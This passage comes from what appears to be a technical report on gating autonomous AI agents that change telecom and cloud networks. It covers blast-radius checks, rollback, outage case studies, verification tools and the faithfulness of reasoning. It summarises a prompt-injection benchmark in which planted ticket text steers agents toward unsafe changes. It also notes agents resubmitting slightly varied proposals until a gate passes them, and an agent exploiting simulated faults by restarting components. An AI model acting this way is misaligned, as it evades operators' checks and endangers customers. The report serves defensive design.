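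Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, describes a three-part calculation from the production network of a large cloud provider. The first part uses the topology (the map of network connections) to find the services and customers that would suffer if an action failed or had unexpected results. The second checks whether enough redundancy remains to absorb the loss of the target. The third checks for other operations in progress that could compound the effect. If the result exceeds a threshold the operator has set, the system blocks the action and escalates it.

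Suppose a site called Eastfield serves 6,000 customers over two links, A and B, each with a capacity of 10 gigabits per second. A carries 3 and B carries 4. At 01:30 the agent proposes to turn off A for a few minutes to clear a fault. Traffic could still go through B, which would carry 7 of its 10 gigabits per second, so no customer should lose service. The site would have no spare path while A was off, but many operators would accept that at night.

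The following night, the agent makes the same proposal with the same traffic, but a technician has booked link B for 01:45 to replace an optical component. At 01:30 the telemetry shows two healthy links, and the first two parts of the calculation give the same results as the night before. If the technician unplugs B while A is still off, all 6,000 customers lose their connection. The third part detects this risk only if it uses the maintenance calendar as well as the telemetry and covers the whole time A might stay off, which should include the time needed to repair A if its port fails to come back on.

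The calculation can also fail if one agent proposes to turn off A at the same moment as another proposes to turn off B. Both links may still be working when the proposals are checked, so both proposals may pass. Agents in Malik's system lock a device before changing it. That would not help at Eastfield if the two links ended on different routers, so the gate would need to lock the pair of links that back each other up.

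The map can also miss dependencies. Two links that look independent may run through the same duct in the street, and a routing change can affect routers that carry none of the target's traffic. Malik reports that no autonomous action exceeded its predicted blast radius, but doesn't give the number of actions or the size of the predictions. The result could therefore reflect pessimistic predictions rather than accurate ones.

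### Ways of undoing a change

So that an action can be undone, Smith and Pai require the software to first save a snapshot of the target's configuration, or of its operating state if the action will change that instead. If the software can't read this information, it must not take the action. Snapshots stay in the log for at least a year by default, so an engineer can restore one by hand much later. Restoring an old snapshot needs care, however, because it can also erase legitimate changes that other people have made since.

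A snapshot stored elsewhere is useless if software can no longer reach the device. *NETCONF Protocol* (Enns, 2011), the standard also known as RFC 6241, addresses this with an optional feature called the confirmed commit, which lets the device undo the change itself. The software sends a change marked as provisional, and the device applies it at once and starts a timer. If the software sends a second, ordinary commit before the timer runs out, the change becomes permanent. Otherwise, the device must restore the earlier configuration. The default limit is 600 seconds, according to the text of the standard that Hansford (2013) quotes in *RFC Errata*.

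The IETF's *Errata Held for Document Update* notice repeats two further rules. The device also reverts the change if it restarts before the confirmation. It does the same if the session that sent the change ends early, unless the software requested in advance that the change outlast the session.

Juniper Networks explains in *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* that the automatic reversal restores access after a change that has locked the operator out. At Northport, turning off the protected link would have stopped the confirmation from reaching the router. With a confirmed commit, the router would have turned the port back on within about ten minutes, without anyone having to drive to the site.

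The software should confirm a change only after checks on the network have passed, and preferably over a new connection, which proves that the device is still reachable. If it confirms automatically, straight after the change, the rollback timer gives no protection. A confirmed commit covers only configuration. It can't undo operations such as restarting a card or clearing a session, because the device has no earlier configuration to return to.

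An agent can't always tell whether there is anything to undo. *UndoBench* (2026), a set of tests that measures an agent's ability to recover separately from its ability to do the task, gives the example of a payment service that charges a customer but whose reply is lost, so the agent sees only a timeout. A network agent might then repeat a change that has already taken effect. Repeating a command that sets a routing cost to 1,000 does no harm, but repeating one that switches a port to the opposite of its present state returns the port to its original state. Malik's system requires each tool to declare whether repeating it gives the same result. If it doesn't, the software should read the device's state before repeating or reversing anything.

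When an agent has made several changes, someone also has to decide how many to reverse. The rollbacks that Ma and colleagues require include undoing a single step, which suits a local error, and undoing a whole task, which suits a failed attempt to set up a new service. In the latter case, the supervisor removes everything the agent configured on every device involved. A context rollback undoes all the tasks in one continuing interaction. In their example, an agent carries out three tasks while troubleshooting a fault, and the supervisor then realises that the whole line of investigation was wrong.

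A larger rollback isn't always safer. In the earlier case of the two data centres, the agent moved traffic off a corrupting link and, twelve hours later, turned off a port on the backup path. Reversing only the second change would have restored the backup, while reversing both would also have sent traffic back over the corrupting link. Because the two changes belonged to separate repairs, a context-level rollback might not have grouped them together.

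### An agent that may take only actions it can undo

The best experimental evidence on undoing agents' actions comes from cloud computing. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built *STRATUS*, a system of AI agents that detects, diagnoses and repairs faults in cloud services without human help. A deterministic program decides which agent runs when. The detection and diagnosis agents have read-only access, the mitigation agent can make changes, and a separate undo agent reverses them.

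The software blocks any change that has no matching undo operation. It replaces some destructive commands with reversible ones. For example, when the agent tries to delete a file, the tool moves it to a backup volume instead. The software records each change on a stack, together with the state before it, and the undo agent reverses the changes from newest to oldest.

Chen and colleagues group changes into transactions of at most 20 commands. To judge a transaction, they give the system's condition a severity score:

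severity = w₁ × active alerts + w₂ × broken service agreements + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights are positive numbers, and a complete crash scores infinity. The software records the state, runs the commands and computes the score again. If the score is higher than before, the undo agent restores the recorded state. Otherwise, the changes are kept. In one of the paper's examples, emptying a faulty machine temporarily raises the score from 12 to 18, but the score ends at 9, so the changes are kept. In another, a faulty software image raises the score from 15 to 24 and then 30, and the undo agent returns it to 15.

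They use this rule to prove that the severity between transactions never exceeds its value when the fault began. This is because a successful transaction can't end at a higher severity than it started, a failed one returns to its starting point, and reading changes nothing. The proof assumes that undoing is exact and that only one agent makes changes at a time.

The guarantee also does not cover what happens inside a transaction. Chen and colleagues treat the scores of 24 and 30 as hidden because other agents never see those states, but customers would experience them. On a phone network, a repair that made things twice as bad for five minutes before it was undone would still have dropped people's calls.

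Undoing failed repairs helped a great deal in a small test on simulated cloud faults, run with the 2024 model GPT-4o. STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems in the AIOpsLab benchmark when it could undo a failed repair and try again, while the next best agent solved 6. STRATUS solved only 3 when it could retry without undoing, and 2 when it had a single attempt. Chen and colleagues attribute the poor result without undoing to failed repairs that left the system harder to fix.

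STRATUS also solved 9 of 18 problems in a second benchmark, ITBench. That result is weaker evidence for the value of undoing actions, because in eight problems the agent exploited a simulated fault that disappeared when it restarted the affected component. Restarting wouldn't fix a wrong setting or broken hardware.

Much of the benefit came from trial and error. The system retried at least once in more than 80 per cent of the AIOpsLab problems, and at least five times in more than 30 per cent. A simulated service can tolerate failed attempts, but on a live router each one may interrupt customers. Smith and Pai's default of three retries would rule out many of these repeated attempts.

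Networks are also harder to restore than the systems in these tests. Cloud platforms such as Kubernetes keep a record of the state they should be in and continually adjust themselves to match it, so an agent can often undo a change by restoring the old record. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult when an application has internal state or interacts with outside systems. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, lists undoable actions among its recommended practices for agents, but notes that the evidence for these practices comes mainly from software repositories and test environments.

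### What the old configuration does not bring back

A router can return to its exact earlier configuration while much of the damage remains. The most serious example is an emergency call that failed during the fault. The caller may try again or find another phone, but rolling back the configuration cannot undo the delay in sending an ambulance.

Sessions such as phone calls, file transfers and private connections between offices also end when their network path disappears, and the people or programs using them have to start again. After a large failure, millions of phones may try to register with the network at once, which can overload the systems that admit them. Restoring service then takes longer than restoring the configuration, because the operator has to let customers back in gradually.

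Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which destinations they can deliver traffic to, and each network passes these announcements on, so a route can spread beyond the operator's control. If a faulty change announces a wrong route, restoring the old settings withdraws the announcement, but other companies' routers still have to process the withdrawal, and the operator can't speed that up.

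Management access may also be lost, and then the rollback can't be started from outside the device. A plain "reversible" in the registry therefore overstates how easily many actions can be undone. The entry could record what the undo restores, how long it takes and which connection it needs. Developers should fill in these details assuming the action has gone badly wrong, since that is when someone will want to undo it.

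### The Rogers outage of July 2022

On 8 July 2022, more than 12 million customers of the Canadian operator Rogers lost mobile, internet and home phone service. Rogers staff, not an AI agent, made the change that caused the outage. The Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), the country's regulator, published Xona Partners' independent investigation, *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024).

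Rogers was partway through a seven-phase upgrade of its core network, which carried its mobile and fixed-line traffic. At 4:43 a.m., during the sixth phase, staff deleted a filter from the distribution routers. The filter had limited the routes that passed from BGP into OSPF, which Rogers used internally. Without it, the distribution routers sent the core routers far more routes than they could hold. The core routers had no limit on how many routes they would accept, and they began to fail within two minutes. Services went down across the country.

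Xona Partners found that Rogers first rated the upgrade as high risk. After the early phases succeeded, an algorithm that gave weight to past success lowered the rating to medium and then, for the change that caused the outage, to low. Under a low rating, staff didn't have to seek higher approval, examine the change more closely or test it in a laboratory. Xona Partners concluded that the low rating went against normal industry practice, which is to treat changes to route filters as high risk.

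The damage spread through routing messages to core routers whose configuration nobody had touched in that step. The blast radius was easy to underestimate because a map of the customers connected through the one distribution router would have shown a regional failure at worst. A useful calculation has to include every router that receives routing messages from the target, as well as the traffic that passes through it.

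The change also looked easy to reverse, since staff only had to restore a deleted filter. But Rogers's management network depended on the core that had failed, so staff couldn't reach the routers remotely, and the company had to send people to the sites. Many employees couldn't phone each other because they used Rogers phones. Staff had also made several changes in the same maintenance window and at first suspected the wrong one, and it took them about 14 hours to find the cause.

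Rogers hadn't set its core or distribution routers to undo a change automatically if an engineer lost access before confirming it. Xona Partners consider it unclear whether automatic reversal would have helped on the distribution routers. A timer set to NETCONF's default would have restored the filter at about 4:53, when the core was already failing. That might have stopped the flood, but the crashed routers would still have needed to recover.

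Many customers couldn't reach emergency services during the outage. Rogers's radio masts were still working, so many phones stayed connected to them and did not switch to another operator's network to make emergency calls. When service returned, Rogers reconnected phones gradually to avoid too many registering at once, a lesson it had learned from an outage the year before. It had restored most service by the next morning.

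### Ratings that learn from past success

Rogers learned something about the team and the procedure from the first five phases, but little about deleting a route filter, which was a different kind of change. Even if all six phases had been alike, five successes in a row would have been weak evidence, because an action that fails 45 per cent of the time still has about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding five times running.

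The algorithm also lowered the change's severity rating because earlier phases had succeeded. A good record can lower the estimated chance that an action fails, but it doesn't reduce the number of customers who lose service if it does fail, or make the damage easier to undo. An operator that rates harm and reversibility separately from the track record would have kept this change rated as severe, however many phases had succeeded.

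The danger is greater with agents because they build up successes quickly. An agent making five changes an hour can record a hundred in 20 hours, most of them on easy faults. If software pooled those results, a day of clearing counters could lower the rating of a routing change the agent had never attempted. A rating should therefore depend only on records of the same action on similar equipment in similar conditions. Software could raise a harm rating by itself, for instance when a backup link goes down. Only a person could lower the minimum rating the operator has set for that type of action.

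Rogers has since replaced its algorithm. Xona Partners judge that the new one would have rated the change that caused the outage as high risk, because it places such changes in a restricted class that needs stricter audits and approval. The CRTC noted in its *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* (2024) that Rogers had addressed the cause of the outage and confirmed that it had carried out all the recommended measures. Xona Partners were more guarded about the algorithm, which they described as complex and said could be evaluated only in use.

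## Checking a proposed action before it runs

After an operator has written its bounds and rated its actions, the gate must test each proposal as it arrives. Suppose Eastfield, the site with 6,000 customers and two 10-gigabit-per-second links, is in the region whose bounds appear above. At 11:05 on a weekday, link A is carrying 3.5 gigabits per second and corrupting some of its packets, while link B is carrying 4.5. The agent proposes to set A's cost to 800, which would move its traffic onto B. The operator has added a rule requiring an approved change record for any cost change on a link to a customer site between 08:00 and 18:00, and the agent attaches a note that change 4471 covers the work.

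### Reading the request

The gate first parses the model's output into an action type, a target and a number. It rejects the proposal if a field is missing or if the cost arrives as "about 800". If software guessed what the model meant, it would be running an action that nobody had proposed. In their survey of AI agents in network and cloud operations, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) favour structured proposals because other software can check them against policy, replay them and reuse them as tests after an incident.

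The gate then finds "set link cost" in the registry and on the allow list, and matches "Eastfield A" to one port at each end of the link. If the operator's inventory lists two links under that name, the gate stops. Otherwise it checks that the link belongs to the region's equipment and is not a protected target, that the cost is between 10 and 2,000, and that the number of recent changes in the log is within the rate limits. The proposal passes all these tests.

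Simple comparisons like these take microseconds, while predicting a change's effect on the network can take minutes, so it makes sense to run the comparisons first. If every test has to pass, the order doesn't affect the verdict unless something changes while the tests are running. Just before the action runs, the gate should therefore repeat any test whose result can go out of date.

### Looking up authorisation in a trusted record

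The gate uses its own credentials to retrieve change 4471 from the operator's change-management system. The record has to show that someone with authority approved this action, on this link, with this value, for a period that includes 11:05. An approval for link B, or for a cost of 80 on link A, doesn't count.

The agent's note is no substitute, because the agent may have copied it from text that almost anyone could write. Bilal and colleagues divide sources into authoritative (such as policies written as code and verified network maps), consultative (such as manuals and tickets) and untrusted (such as chat logs). A ticket can help the agent diagnose a fault, but it shouldn't authorise anything, even if someone has written in it that a manager approved the repair.

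In *NetInjectBench*, Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (July 2026) measured how much this separation matters. Their benchmark has 130 scenarios in which an agent reads an item such as a ticket, alert or log and then chooses one tool. In 80 of them, the item contains text meant to steer the agent towards an unsafe action. Another 40 are ordinary tasks, and the last 10 call for a major configuration change that the operator really has approved. Testing three small models gave 240 attack cases and 30 cases with an approved change.

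| Defence | Unsafe actions in attack cases | Approved changes that still worked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 30 of 30 |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 25.6% | 30 of 30 |
| A second call to the model, to judge the proposal | 10% | Not tested |
| Static allow list without configuration changes | 5% | 0 of 30 |
| Gate that reads trusted approval records | 0% (0 of 240) | 30 of 30 |

The static allow list was fairly safe, but it refused every configuration change, even approved ones. The gate checked for an approved status, an active maintenance window, a change number, and a match on the tool, the device and the exact modification. If any check failed, the gate substituted a harmless action such as fetching logs. The final action was useful in 99 per cent of the attack cases.

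The gate's perfect score follows largely from the benchmark's design. None of the attacks came with a valid approval record, so a gate that requires one should stop every unapproved configuration change unless it has a bug. The result is still useful because it shows the gate can stop these changes without obstructing legitimate ones. It should also carry over to other models better than the results in the other rows. With safety instructions alone, one model took unsafe actions in 64 per cent of attack cases and another in 4 per cent. The models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so these percentages are a poor guide to how a current model would behave.

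Shayoni and colleagues assume that the approval records are intact. An attacker in their tests can write a convincing ticket but can't alter the approval status, the approved device or the maintenance window. If an attacker could change those fields, the gate couldn't tell a forged approval from a real one. An operator has to make sure the agent's own account can't edit them, which takes some care if the agent also opens tickets in the same system. The gate should also mark each approval as used, or the agent could repeat a change that someone approved once.

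### Turning written policy into tests

Many of an operator's rules for changes exist only in documents written for people. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that turns such a document into a gate. A language model proposes the rules in advance, and ordinary software checks and repairs them. The gate then decides on each tool call without using a model.

The rules themselves needed checking. In one case the policy required the agent to authenticate a customer before any action, and the model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that perform authentication. A network operator could get the same deadlock from "read the link's counters before acting on it" if the rule also blocked the query that reads the counters. Other rules depended on information that the relevant tool doesn't receive. Because of structural defects like these, the compiler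 repaired or rejected 37 per cent of the candidate rules for an airline's policy and 13 per cent for a retailer's.

A well-formed rule can still block good work. Yu and colleagues look for such rules by testing them on recorded sessions of an agent that had no gate. One rule they tried during development would have blocked 96 per cent of the calls it governed in sessions where the agent had succeeded. A network operator could test a new set of rules on last year's successful changes before switching it on.

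In simulated customer service, the compiled gate cut the share of state-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent for the airline and from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent for the retailer. The agent completed at least as many tasks as before. But in a separate set of 16 banking tasks, the completion rate fell from 79 to 71 per cent, partly because the gate blocked a legitimate payment to an account that appeared only in a bill. With so few tasks, the size of the gate's effect on completion is uncertain.

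Nobody has tested NOMOS on a network, and some of its assumptions would need to change. The gate takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the agent's own claims. That works when a customer confirms a booking, but on a network an engineer's chat message is weaker evidence than an approval record, and NetInjectBench treats such messages as untrusted. The compiler can only remove rules that malfunction, so an engineer should also check that the remaining rules match what the policy means.

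### Confirming that the data are fresh and correct

Change 4471 matches the proposal, so the gate checks the network data next. It reads the counters for both links itself, because an agent might have checked link A but not link B, which would leave a gap in the evidence. The readings are 15 seconds old, within the region's 60-second limit.

Recent data can still be wrong. *CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) studied all the major outages between 2019 and 2024 in a large cloud provider's network, where a central controller chooses the paths for traffic. More than a third of them began with incorrect inputs to the controller. In one case, a faulty update caused software to assemble a map of the network before every router had replied. The map omitted about a third of the available capacity, so the controller throttled traffic that the network could have carried. The operator's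 existing checks, which looked for an empty map or an empty region, did not catch the error.

CrossCheck compares measurements that should agree, such as the number of bytes leaving one end of a link and the number arriving at the other. If a bug at Eastfield made one router report 4.5 gigabits per second on link B when the true figure was 6.5, the router at the far end would still report 6.5. The error matters because the cost change would fill B completely if the link were already carrying 6.5.

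CrossCheck ran alongside a production network for four weeks without controlling anything. It caught the only incorrect input known to have occurred and raised no false alarms in normal operation. One incident is weak evidence, but in simulation CrossCheck also caught every case in which the traffic estimate was off by 5 per cent or more. It is more accurate on larger networks, which provide more measurements to compare, so a region of 12 routers would benefit less than a global network.

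### Predicting what the change will do

The gate must now check whether the network would still satisfy its invariants, the properties that must hold after every change. Bilal and colleagues define four common invariants in terms of the path that traffic takes. They write F(v, c) for the router to which router v sends traffic of class c. Applying F repeatedly from a starting point s traces the path.

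| Invariant | What the path must do | Example at Eastfield |
|---|---|---|
| Reach(s, t, c) | End at t, with no drop or loop | Customers can reach both data centres |
| Isolate(s, t, c) | Fail to satisfy Reach(s, t, c) | Customers can't reach the management plane |
| Waypoint(s, t, w, c) | Satisfy Reach(s, t, c) and pass through w | Internet traffic passes through the firewall |
| LoopFree(s, c) | Visit no router twice | Packets don't circulate between routers |

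A change can satisfy one invariant while breaking another. If the firewall were only on the route through link A, moving traffic to link B would keep customers connected but bypass the firewall.

Verification tools can test these properties before anyone changes a router. Brown, Fogel and colleagues (2023) describe Batfish, one of the best-known tools, in *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool*. Batfish first translates each router's configuration from the manufacturer's language into a common form. It then uses a model of the routing protocols to compute the forwarding tables that the routers would build, given which links are up and what routes neighbouring networks announce. Finally, it uses those tables to search for a packet that would violate the property being tested. If it finds one, it returns the packet and its entry point into the network.

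For the Eastfield proposal, the gate would run this analysis on the current configuration and on a copy with the new cost, then compare the results. The analysis covers every possible packet, whereas a test message checks only one. Brown and colleagues report that it finishes within minutes on networks of thousands of devices.

Someone still has to state the property precisely. "The offices can reach the servers" might mean that every office can reach every server, or only that some office can reach some server. A very strict property can also produce many uninteresting violations, such as packets with forged source addresses that the network should drop.

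Batfish predicts where packets go but doesn't model how much traffic each link carries, so the gate needs a separate calculation for the 90 per cent limit. At Eastfield, adding A's 3.5 gigabits per second to B's 4.5 gives 8, which is 80 per cent of B's capacity. Checking a change that spread traffic over many paths would require a traffic simulator.

The network must also stay safe while a change is taking effect, so Bilal and colleagues require every invariant to hold at every moment from the start of the change to the end. Suppose routers P and Q both normally reach a site over P's link, and a change in routing costs means both should use Q's link instead. If P recomputes its table before Q does, P sends packets to Q and Q sends them back. A tool that examines only the final state would miss this loop, because it disappears once Q recomputes its table.

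### Where the model departs from the network

A prediction can be wrong because the model behind it is inaccurate. Brown and colleagues found that most of Batfish's inaccuracies came from undocumented behaviour in router software. For example, a configuration may apply a filter to a neighbour's routes without defining that filter, and the manufacturer's manual may not describe what the router does then. They now test unusual configurations against emulated routers, which has greatly reduced the errors, though they don't claim that the model always matches reality. They argue that an imperfect model can still catch serious mistakes.

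Krentsel, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification*, are more sceptical of modelling. They gave Batfish 1,500 production configurations from a large cloud provider's network, and all of the configurations failed at the translation stage because they used unsupported features. In a simple test with three routers in a row, Batfish wrongly predicted that the middle router couldn't reach the first. It had ignored an address because two lines of the configuration came in an unexpected order, although the manufacturer's own software accepted that order.

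That error would make a gate block a sound change, which an engineer would soon notice. A model that wrongly predicts success is more dangerous. Krentsel, Ye and colleagues describe a partial outage in which one manufacturer's router sent an unusual but valid routing message that crashed another manufacturer's software. A single idealised model of the protocol can't reproduce an incompatibility between two implementations.

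One proposal is to run the manufacturers' actual software on ordinary servers (emulation) and then apply Batfish's search to the resulting forwarding tables. A copy of a 30-router section of a production network took 12 to 17 minutes to start and then about three minutes to settle after loading its configurations and routes. A gate could keep such a copy running and take a few minutes to check each change, though that may be too slow during an outage.

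Emulation can't reveal faults in the physical hardware, and a single run shows only one of the possible orders in which messages might arrive. Testing every combination of failed links would take too many runs, so a model is better for that. *Aether* (Auge, Betts and colleagues, 2026) compares the methods on how closely they match the real network and how large a network they can handle.

| Method | Fidelity | Scale | Main limitation |
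|---|---|---|---|
| Model, such as Batfish | Low to medium | High | Covers packet routing but not traffic levels |
| Simulation | Medium | Medium | Needs the network's topology from another tool |
| Emulation | High | Low | Uses a lot of computing power |
| Physical copy | Highest | Lowest | Covers only a small part of the network |

A network digital twin combines several of these methods with regularly updated data from the live network. In the individual draft *Network Digital Twin and Agentic AI based Architecture*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) envisage agents testing their configuration changes and repairs in a twin before deploying them. Aether, from Cisco and the Swiss operator Swisscom, is a working example. It compares a snapshot of the production network with a version that includes the proposed change. AI agents choose and run the tests, but a person still approves the deployment.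 Aether detected every error in a set of invented scenarios and past incidents from a large operator, taking six to seven minutes per change.

Aether's agents can tailor tests to the purpose of a change, which a fixed list can't do, but they can also omit a test that turns out to matter. A gate should check the operator's invariants every time, and could run agent-written tests in addition.

Few engineers seem to use verification. Krentsel, Ye and colleagues surveyed 30 network engineers, and 30 per cent had ever tried it. Among those who knew the tools, 74 per cent said that missing support for protocols or features they used was a barrier. The sample was small and came partly from personal contacts, and Batfish has users at many large companies. Even so, an operator should test whether a tool can read its configurations before relying on it. If the tool can't parse a line that the change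 affects, the gate should treat the result as unknown rather than as a pass.

### Recording the verdict

The Eastfield change passes, and the gate logs its decision before releasing the command. A useful log entry includes the exact proposal, the version of the bounds, the readings and approval record the gate used, and the result of each test. An investigator can then rerun the decision and tell whether a bad change got through because of a missing rule, a wrong reading or a bug.

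The agent should get a short reason for any refusal, so that it can propose something better. But it can also vary a proposal slightly until one version passes. If the gate refused a cost change because B would reach 91 per cent of its capacity, the agent might wait for the load to dip for a few seconds and resubmit the change. Counting refused proposals towards the retry limit restricts this.

### What a passed check guarantees

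Bilal and colleagues express the gate as a function:

g(a, E, Π, I) → {allow, deny}

The first input, a, is the proposed action, here setting the cost of link A to 800. E is the evidence trace, the list of queries made and the data each one returned. Π (the Greek capital pi) is the operator's policy, which includes the bounds and the approval rules, and I is the set of invariants. The agent's explanation is not an input. The function has only two outputs, so an operator that also wants to escalate must decide which failures go to a person.

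A more detailed version allows an action only if it satisfies the policy, satisfies the invariants and has a risk score below a threshold. The score is a weighted sum:

Risk(a) = α × Blast(a) + β × Novelty(a) + γ × (1 − Coverage(a))

Blast is the potential impact, Novelty is the distance from changes known to be safe, and Coverage is how well the tests exercise the parts of the configuration that the change affects. The operator chooses the weights, which are written as Greek letters. Including coverage is sensible because passing many tests means little if none of them touches the line being changed.

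However, this sum lets familiarity offset harm. Suppose that each term runs from 0 to 1 and that the weights and the threshold are all 1. A familiar, fully tested change that could affect most customers might score 0.9 + 0 + 0 = 0.9 and pass, while a harmless but unfamiliar one might score 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.2 and fail. Rogers's algorithm similarly lowered a rating because earlier phases had succeeded. A separate limit on the blast radius would prevent familiarity from offsetting a large potential harm.

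A sound gate never allows an action that breaks the rules it checks. According to Bilal and colleagues, however, an allowed action is guaranteed to satisfy only the policies and invariants in the gate's model. It can still go wrong because of conditions outside the model, stale evidence, defects in the checker or a failure in the equipment that carries it out. At Eastfield, for example, both links might run through the same duct. The checker might have a bug, as an audit tool did in Facebook's outage of October 2021. The router might also accept the new cost but fail to update its forwarding hardware, a kind of fault that Krentsel, Ye and colleagues have seen in production.

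### A check that went out of date

Stale evidence caused one of the largest cloud outages of recent years. On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS) disrupted the DynamoDB database and many services that depend on it. The fault was in ordinary automation and involved no AI agent. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that one program regularly produced plans listing the network addresses where customers could reach the database. Three independent copies of a second program applied those plans to DNS, the directory that translates names into addresses.

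Before applying a plan, each copy checked once that the plan was newer than the one already in place. One copy made this check and was then unusually delayed. Meanwhile, another copy applied a much newer plan and started cleaning up old ones. The delayed copy then resumed and, relying on its earlier check, overwrote the new plan with its old one. The clean-up deleted that old plan because it was many generations out of date. Since the deleted plan was now the active one, the entry for the database's main address was left empty.

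The automation couldn't repair the entry because deleting the active plan had left the system in an inconsistent state. Engineers finished restoring the directory by hand at 2:25 a.m., more than two and a half hours after the fault began, and dependent services were still recovering that afternoon. AWS switched off the automation worldwide and said it would fix the timing fault and add further protection against incorrect plans before turning it back on.

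The original check was correct when the software made it. A network gate has the same weakness if it approves a change that another program runs later. Suppose the gate takes three minutes to test the Eastfield proposal in an emulated network. Link B's load could rise from 4.5 to 6 gigabits per second in that time, and the change would then push the link to 95 per cent of its capacity. Human approval could add another hour.

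Each verdict could therefore carry an expiry time and the version of the network state it was based on. Just before sending the command, the enforcement point would reread the loads and confirm that nobody had changed the relevant configuration. Ideally, the configuration check and the change would be a single operation that other software couldn't interrupt, such as "set the cost to 800 only if the configuration is still version 52". If anything relevant had changed, the proposal would go back through the gate.

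### Changes that are safe only separately

Two changes can also do harm together even if each passes a fresh check. *A Network-State Management Service* (Sun, Mahajan and colleagues, 2014) gives an example from Microsoft's data centres. A group of server racks connects to the rest of the network through two switches. One program tries to shut down the first switch because it is corrupting packets, while another tries to shut down the second to upgrade its software. If both go ahead, the racks lose their connection, as Eastfield would if two agents each turned off one of its links.

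Statesman is a system designed to prevent this. Programs can't change the network directly, and Statesman keeps three versions of the network's state. The observed state records how the network is now. Each program writes its requested changes into its own proposed state. The target state combines the changes that Statesman has accepted, including those it hasn't yet made.

Statesman checks the proposals one at a time. It discards any part of a proposal that the latest observed state has made impossible, resolves conflicts with the target state, and adds what remains to a trial copy of the target. It then tests the invariants on that copy. If the request to shut down the first switch arrives first, it passes and is added to the target state. When the second request arrives, the trial copy has both switches off, so Statesman rejects the request, even if the first switch is still running. Statesman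 also retests the target state as the network changes, and holds back accepted changes that are no longer safe.

Microsoft had been running Statesman in ten data centres for several months when the paper appeared. Statesman enforced two invariants: every rack had to stay physically connected to the others and to the outside, and 99 per cent of rack pairs had to keep at least half their normal capacity. In the largest data centre, which had 394,000 items of network state, resolving conflicts and testing the invariants took less than ten seconds.

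Those invariants would not have prevented the earlier failure at the two data centres, where the agent drained one path and later shut off the other. The drained link was still up, so the sites remained physically connected, with exactly half of their original capacity. An operator could prevent this by having the gate count a link as unavailable once an agent has moved traffic off it. Then the second change would have left the trial copy with no usable path, and the gate would have refused it, even though the two changes were twelve hours apart.

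Statesman's rules for resolving clashes would also need some care with AI agents. By default, when two programs wanted different values for the same setting, the newer request won. Sun and colleagues found that this worked because such clashes were rare, but two agents with opposing goals could overwrite each other's changes repeatedly. Statesman also let a program lock a switch or link so that only programs with higher priority could change it, which suits agents better. It could also accept part of a proposal and reject the rest, which might let an agent turn off a port without first moving the traffic away.

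Recent designs differ in how they handle overlapping changes. Malik's cloud system locks devices. Aether compares a proposed change with a snapshot of production, so it would miss another change approved after the snapshot unless someone reran the comparison. Bilal and colleagues give a step-by-step procedure for an agent and its gate but leave the handling of simultaneous changes to whoever implements it. So an operator with several agents can't assume that a gate it buys or builds will merge their proposals. The operator can test this by submitting two changes at once that are safe alone but unsafe together.

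## How far to rely on the agent's explanation and confidence

The gate tests an action without using the agent's reasons for it. People still see those reasons, because an agent usually attaches a diagnosis to its proposal, often with a confidence percentage. An engineer has to decide how far to trust the diagnosis, and an operator has to decide whether software should ever act on the percentage.

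### Reasoning, confidence and evidence

Written reasoning is the text that a model generates on the way to an answer (its chain of thought), along with the shorter explanation it gives at the end. Stated confidence is a number that the model attaches to a conclusion, such as 95 per cent. The evidence trace is the record of queries and results, which Bilal and colleagues write as:

E = ((τ₁, y₁), …, (τₙ, yₙ))

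Here τ₁ is the first query with its arguments, such as "read the error counter at the Eastfield end of link B", and y₁ is the data it returned. The model produces the reasoning and the confidence score, while ordinary software can record the trace without relying on the model.

| Record | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Which causes the model put into words, and any visible error or forbidden plan | That nothing else influenced the answer |
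| Stated confidence | How often similar diagnoses are right, once someone has compared past scores with outcomes | That this diagnosis is right, or that the repair is safe |
| Evidence trace | What data the agent requested, and what came back | That the data were correct, or that the agent interpreted them correctly |

Bilal and colleagues use "narrative drift" to mean a coherent explanation that is only loosely connected to the system under investigation. Someone who reads only the explanation may not notice the drift, but the trace will lack the queries that the explanation depends on.

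Wu describes a way to collect such records with OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for logging what software does. The method records each model call and tool call as a step within one run. The same record then contains both the agent's reasoning and the tool results, so the operator should label which is which and make sure that the agent can't write the tool results itself.

### Two views of what the reasoning is for

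Under the ICON requirements of Ma and colleagues, operators must be able to see the model's reasoning. OBS-1 requires a full record of the agent's chain of thought, its plan, the steps it executed and what it observed on the network. For a configuration change, the record must connect the reasoning to the exact lines changed and to the network's state afterwards. OBS-2 adds how the agent understood its goal, its confidence scores, and the chain of evidence linking the decision to particular alarms or telemetry. Wu explains that operators need to inspect the reasoning to validate the safety or intent of a planned change before it takes effect.

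Smith and Pai call the model "strictly advisory". Their software rejects a parameter outside its permitted range however confident the model is. It does act on the model's doubts. If the model recommends involving a person, or gives a response the software can't parse, the software escalates to a person instead of making the change.

Both drafts keep a record of the agent's reasoning, and Smith and Pai log every prompt and response in full. The drafts differ in how much they rely on that record. Wu proposes inspecting a plan's intent, which works only if the agent's stated reasoning reflects what drove its decision, whereas Smith and Pai's checks work either way. But Smith and Pai also expect the log to let a person reconstruct "the full chain of reasoning", which requires the same assumption that the stated reasoning is accurate.

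### Does written reasoning reflect what drives the answer?

Researchers call a model's reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. They can't observe that process directly, so many ask a question with and without a cue that points to a particular answer. If the cue changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions the cue. For example, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) uses stories about personal disputes and adds a sentence claiming that an expert sides with the narrator.

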